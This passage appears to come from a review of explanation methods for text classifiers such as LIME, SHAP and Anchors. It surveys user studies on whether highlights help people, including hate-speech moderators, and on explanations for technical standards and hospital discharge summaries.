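Half of the film reviews are favourable and half are hostile, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. BERT was almost always right on them, so an ideal reader would score close to 1, a potential gain of nearly 0.5. But people scored 0.87 without help, so highlights could add at most 0.13. On Wikipedia, where BERT was also almost always right, people scored only 0.62 without help, so highlights could add up to 0.38. Sentence highlights added 0.03, if they added anything, so they did not convey what BERT had found in the articles. Telling people BERT's label would probably have helped much more.

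Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also describes user research in which explanations of single predictions helped people no more than the model's confidence scores did. These findings cover many kinds of data, so they cannot show whether text is particularly difficult.

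A trial with professional moderators had a better result. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts as text alone, a third with the rule that the post had supposedly broken, and a third with the relevant phrases marked and labelled. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" would be marked as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

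The general rule made no difference to the moderators' speed. The marked phrases saved them an average of 1.34 seconds per post out of about 18, or 7.4%, without reducing accuracy. Over 1,000 posts, that comes to 22 minutes. Nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. All three had seen the marked phrases in their first batch, when they were still getting used to the posts.

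However, people marked the phrases, not an explanation method. Calabrese and colleagues included some wrong explanations to imitate a fallible system, but 80% were correct. They chose not to use a program to produce the explanations because the best one available at the time had an F-score of only 53%. Their result is an estimate of what good explanations could achieve. It also suggests that labelling the role of each phrase can help people more than quoting the rule, even when they know the rules well.

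### Which explanations people like

Hase and Bansal also asked their students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On the reviews, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, although it had raised accuracy by less than a point. The ratings did not reliably indicate when an explanation would help. On text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in a student's chance of predicting correctly.

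In *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024), people preferred different explanations from the ones that saved them time. The 42 participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with and without explanations. Two of the four kinds of explanation, LIME and Anchors, explained individual reviews. The other two, a decision tree and a logistic regression trained to imitate the classifier, gave rules and important words for the classifier as a whole.

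| Explanation | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | Chosen as most trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression words | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree rules | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | 2.55 | 2 |

Participants tended to answer faster with rules, so Cesarini and colleagues judged Anchors the most useful of the four methods. Yet only one of the 39 people who gave a valid answer trusted its explanation most. The result on speed is tentative because each participant answered only one question with each kind of explanation and one with no explanation. A faster answer also isn't necessarily better, since someone who follows a rule may not read the review.

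Some participants said they had chosen an explanation because its words were related to films or it sounded like a review, which are judgements of plausibility. The most trusted explanation, the logistic regression, was also accurate. It matched the classifier's predictions on 99% of reviews, whereas the decision tree matched them on 76%. The classifier was linear, so another linear model could imitate it easily. People who judged explanations of a transformer by the same criterion might trust an inaccurate one.

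Researchers still evaluate explanations of text by asking people which they prefer. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool for grouping words into larger units before scoring them. In its user study, participants compared an explanation based on these units with two automatic ones and picked the one that best informed them of the model's logic and correctness. Larger units may well be easier to read, but Hase and Bansal's ratings are a reason not to treat participants' preferences as proof of better understanding.

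### Finding the evidence in long documents

Readers are more likely to miss something in a long report than in a film review, so good highlights should help more with reports. Researchers have tested explanation methods on technical standards and hospital records, but in the three trials below they compared or inspected the methods' output without giving it to engineers, medical coders or doctors at work. The trials therefore measure whether the highlights look right or how the classifier reacts to changes, but not whether professionals do better with the highlights.

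Long documents also make explanations slower to compute, though how much slower depends on the method. Cesarini and colleagues found that SHAP's average time per review rose from 0.2 seconds with a vocabulary of 100 words to 40 seconds with 1,000. With 10,000 words, it needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory. LIME took about 1.1 seconds at every vocabulary size, presumably because it deletes only words that the review contains. Their classifier was a simple linear one, and a transformer takes longer to run, especially on long documents. If each run takes 0.06 seconds, running the classifier on LIME's usual 5,000 altered copies of a document takes five minutes.

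Beckh, Jacob and colleagues (2024) encountered delays of this size in *Limitations of Feature Attribution in Long Text Classification of Standards*. They worked with about 1,000 standards, long documents in technical language, in which people had marked the evidence for their labels. The task was to assess each standard's technological suitability, using one or more labels. The average explanation took at least five minutes to compute, so explaining 1,000 standards once each would take at least 83 hours.

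The highlights from the two tested methods did not overlap with the evidence people had marked. The methods may still have been faithful to the classifier, but an engineer checking a label would have had to find the evidence without help.

*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) reported a much better result on hospital records. Hospitals assign standard codes to each patient's diagnoses and procedures, partly to calculate bills. Classifiers can suggest codes from the discharge summary, which a doctor writes when the patient leaves. An explanation should show the coder which words support each code. The records averaged about 2,000 words, and professional coders had marked the evidence for the correct codes, typically a phrase of about two words.

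Beckh and colleagues used a method that multiplies a transformer's attention to each token by a gradient-based score. They chose it over LIME and KernelSHAP, which they consider too demanding for this task. Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024) had tested the method on medical coding. Beckh and colleagues used 586 cases from 61 discharge summaries to compare a classifier trained with the marked evidence to one trained without it.

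| Highlights compared with the coders' evidence | Trained on marked evidence | Not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same | 15% | 11% |
| Every marked phrase hit, all other highlights nearby | 17% | 21% |
| Some overlap | 48% | 45% |
| No overlap | 18% | 20% |
| Nothing highlighted | 2% | 3% |

At least one highlighted token was correct in about 80% of cases for the first classifier and 78% for the second. That may be enough to direct a coder to the right part of the record, though a case in the "some overlap" row could also contain highlights far from any marked evidence. Two of the researchers read the highlights in the cases without overlap and found that about half had the same meaning as the marked evidence. The classifiers often highlighted the same condition in several places, while the coders had marked only as much as they needed.

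The figures include explanations for correct codes that the classifier would not have suggested, such as the 212 of 586 that the first classifier missed. The test did not cover explanations for codes that the classifier suggested wrongly, where a convincing highlight could do the most damage, because coders had not marked any evidence for those codes.

Highlights probably suit medical coding better than the assessment of standards, because the evidence for a diagnosis is often its name, while a standard's suitability may not correspond to any particular phrase. Across the collection, coders marked evidence for high blood pressure 133 times, but in only eight different forms, such as "hypertension" and "HTN". The evidence for a history of smoking took 19 forms in 20 cases, including "the distant past". Even familiar medical terms can cause trouble when the model splits them into pieces. Both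 classifiers missed "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which the model had split into nine tokens because it was in capitals.

Predictions of how long a patient will stay in hospital are harder to explain, since no single phrase gives the answer. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) trained ModernBERT on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether each patient had stayed longer than the median. It then explained 20 predictions with LIME and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens in each.

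Removing the first one or two tokens usually lowered the classifier's confidence sharply. After the third or fourth, removing more made little difference, so a doctor who read all ten tokens would give too much weight to most of them. The most frequent tokens included "no", "and", "Your" and underscores. Once the researchers filtered these out, medical terms such as "pain" and "cystoscopy" were the most frequent.

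The filtered list is more plausible, but it could be less faithful. The underscores probably mark names and dates removed to protect patients' privacy. Longer stays may produce more underscores, so the classifier could be using them as a real clue, as the newsgroup classifier used "Posting" and "Host". Removing "no" is also risky in medicine, where "no fever" and "fever" have opposite meanings. Miok and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can discard words that matter in context and suggest identifying medical phrases before removing common words.

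They also wrote an artificial note about a woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and chest pain, and used LIME to make 500 altered copies. For 86 of them (17.2%), the classifier put the probability of a long stay above 0.75, although some of these copies were almost meaningless. One began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes" and scored 0.778. Miok and colleagues regard this as a fundamental flaw in methods that delete words. High confidence in a broken note shows that the classifier doesn't need complete sentences, but it doesn't show that LIME's scores are wrong. The broken note still contained the words "chronic disease", and if the classifier treats those words as a sign of a long stay wherever they occur, a high LIME score for them would be correct.
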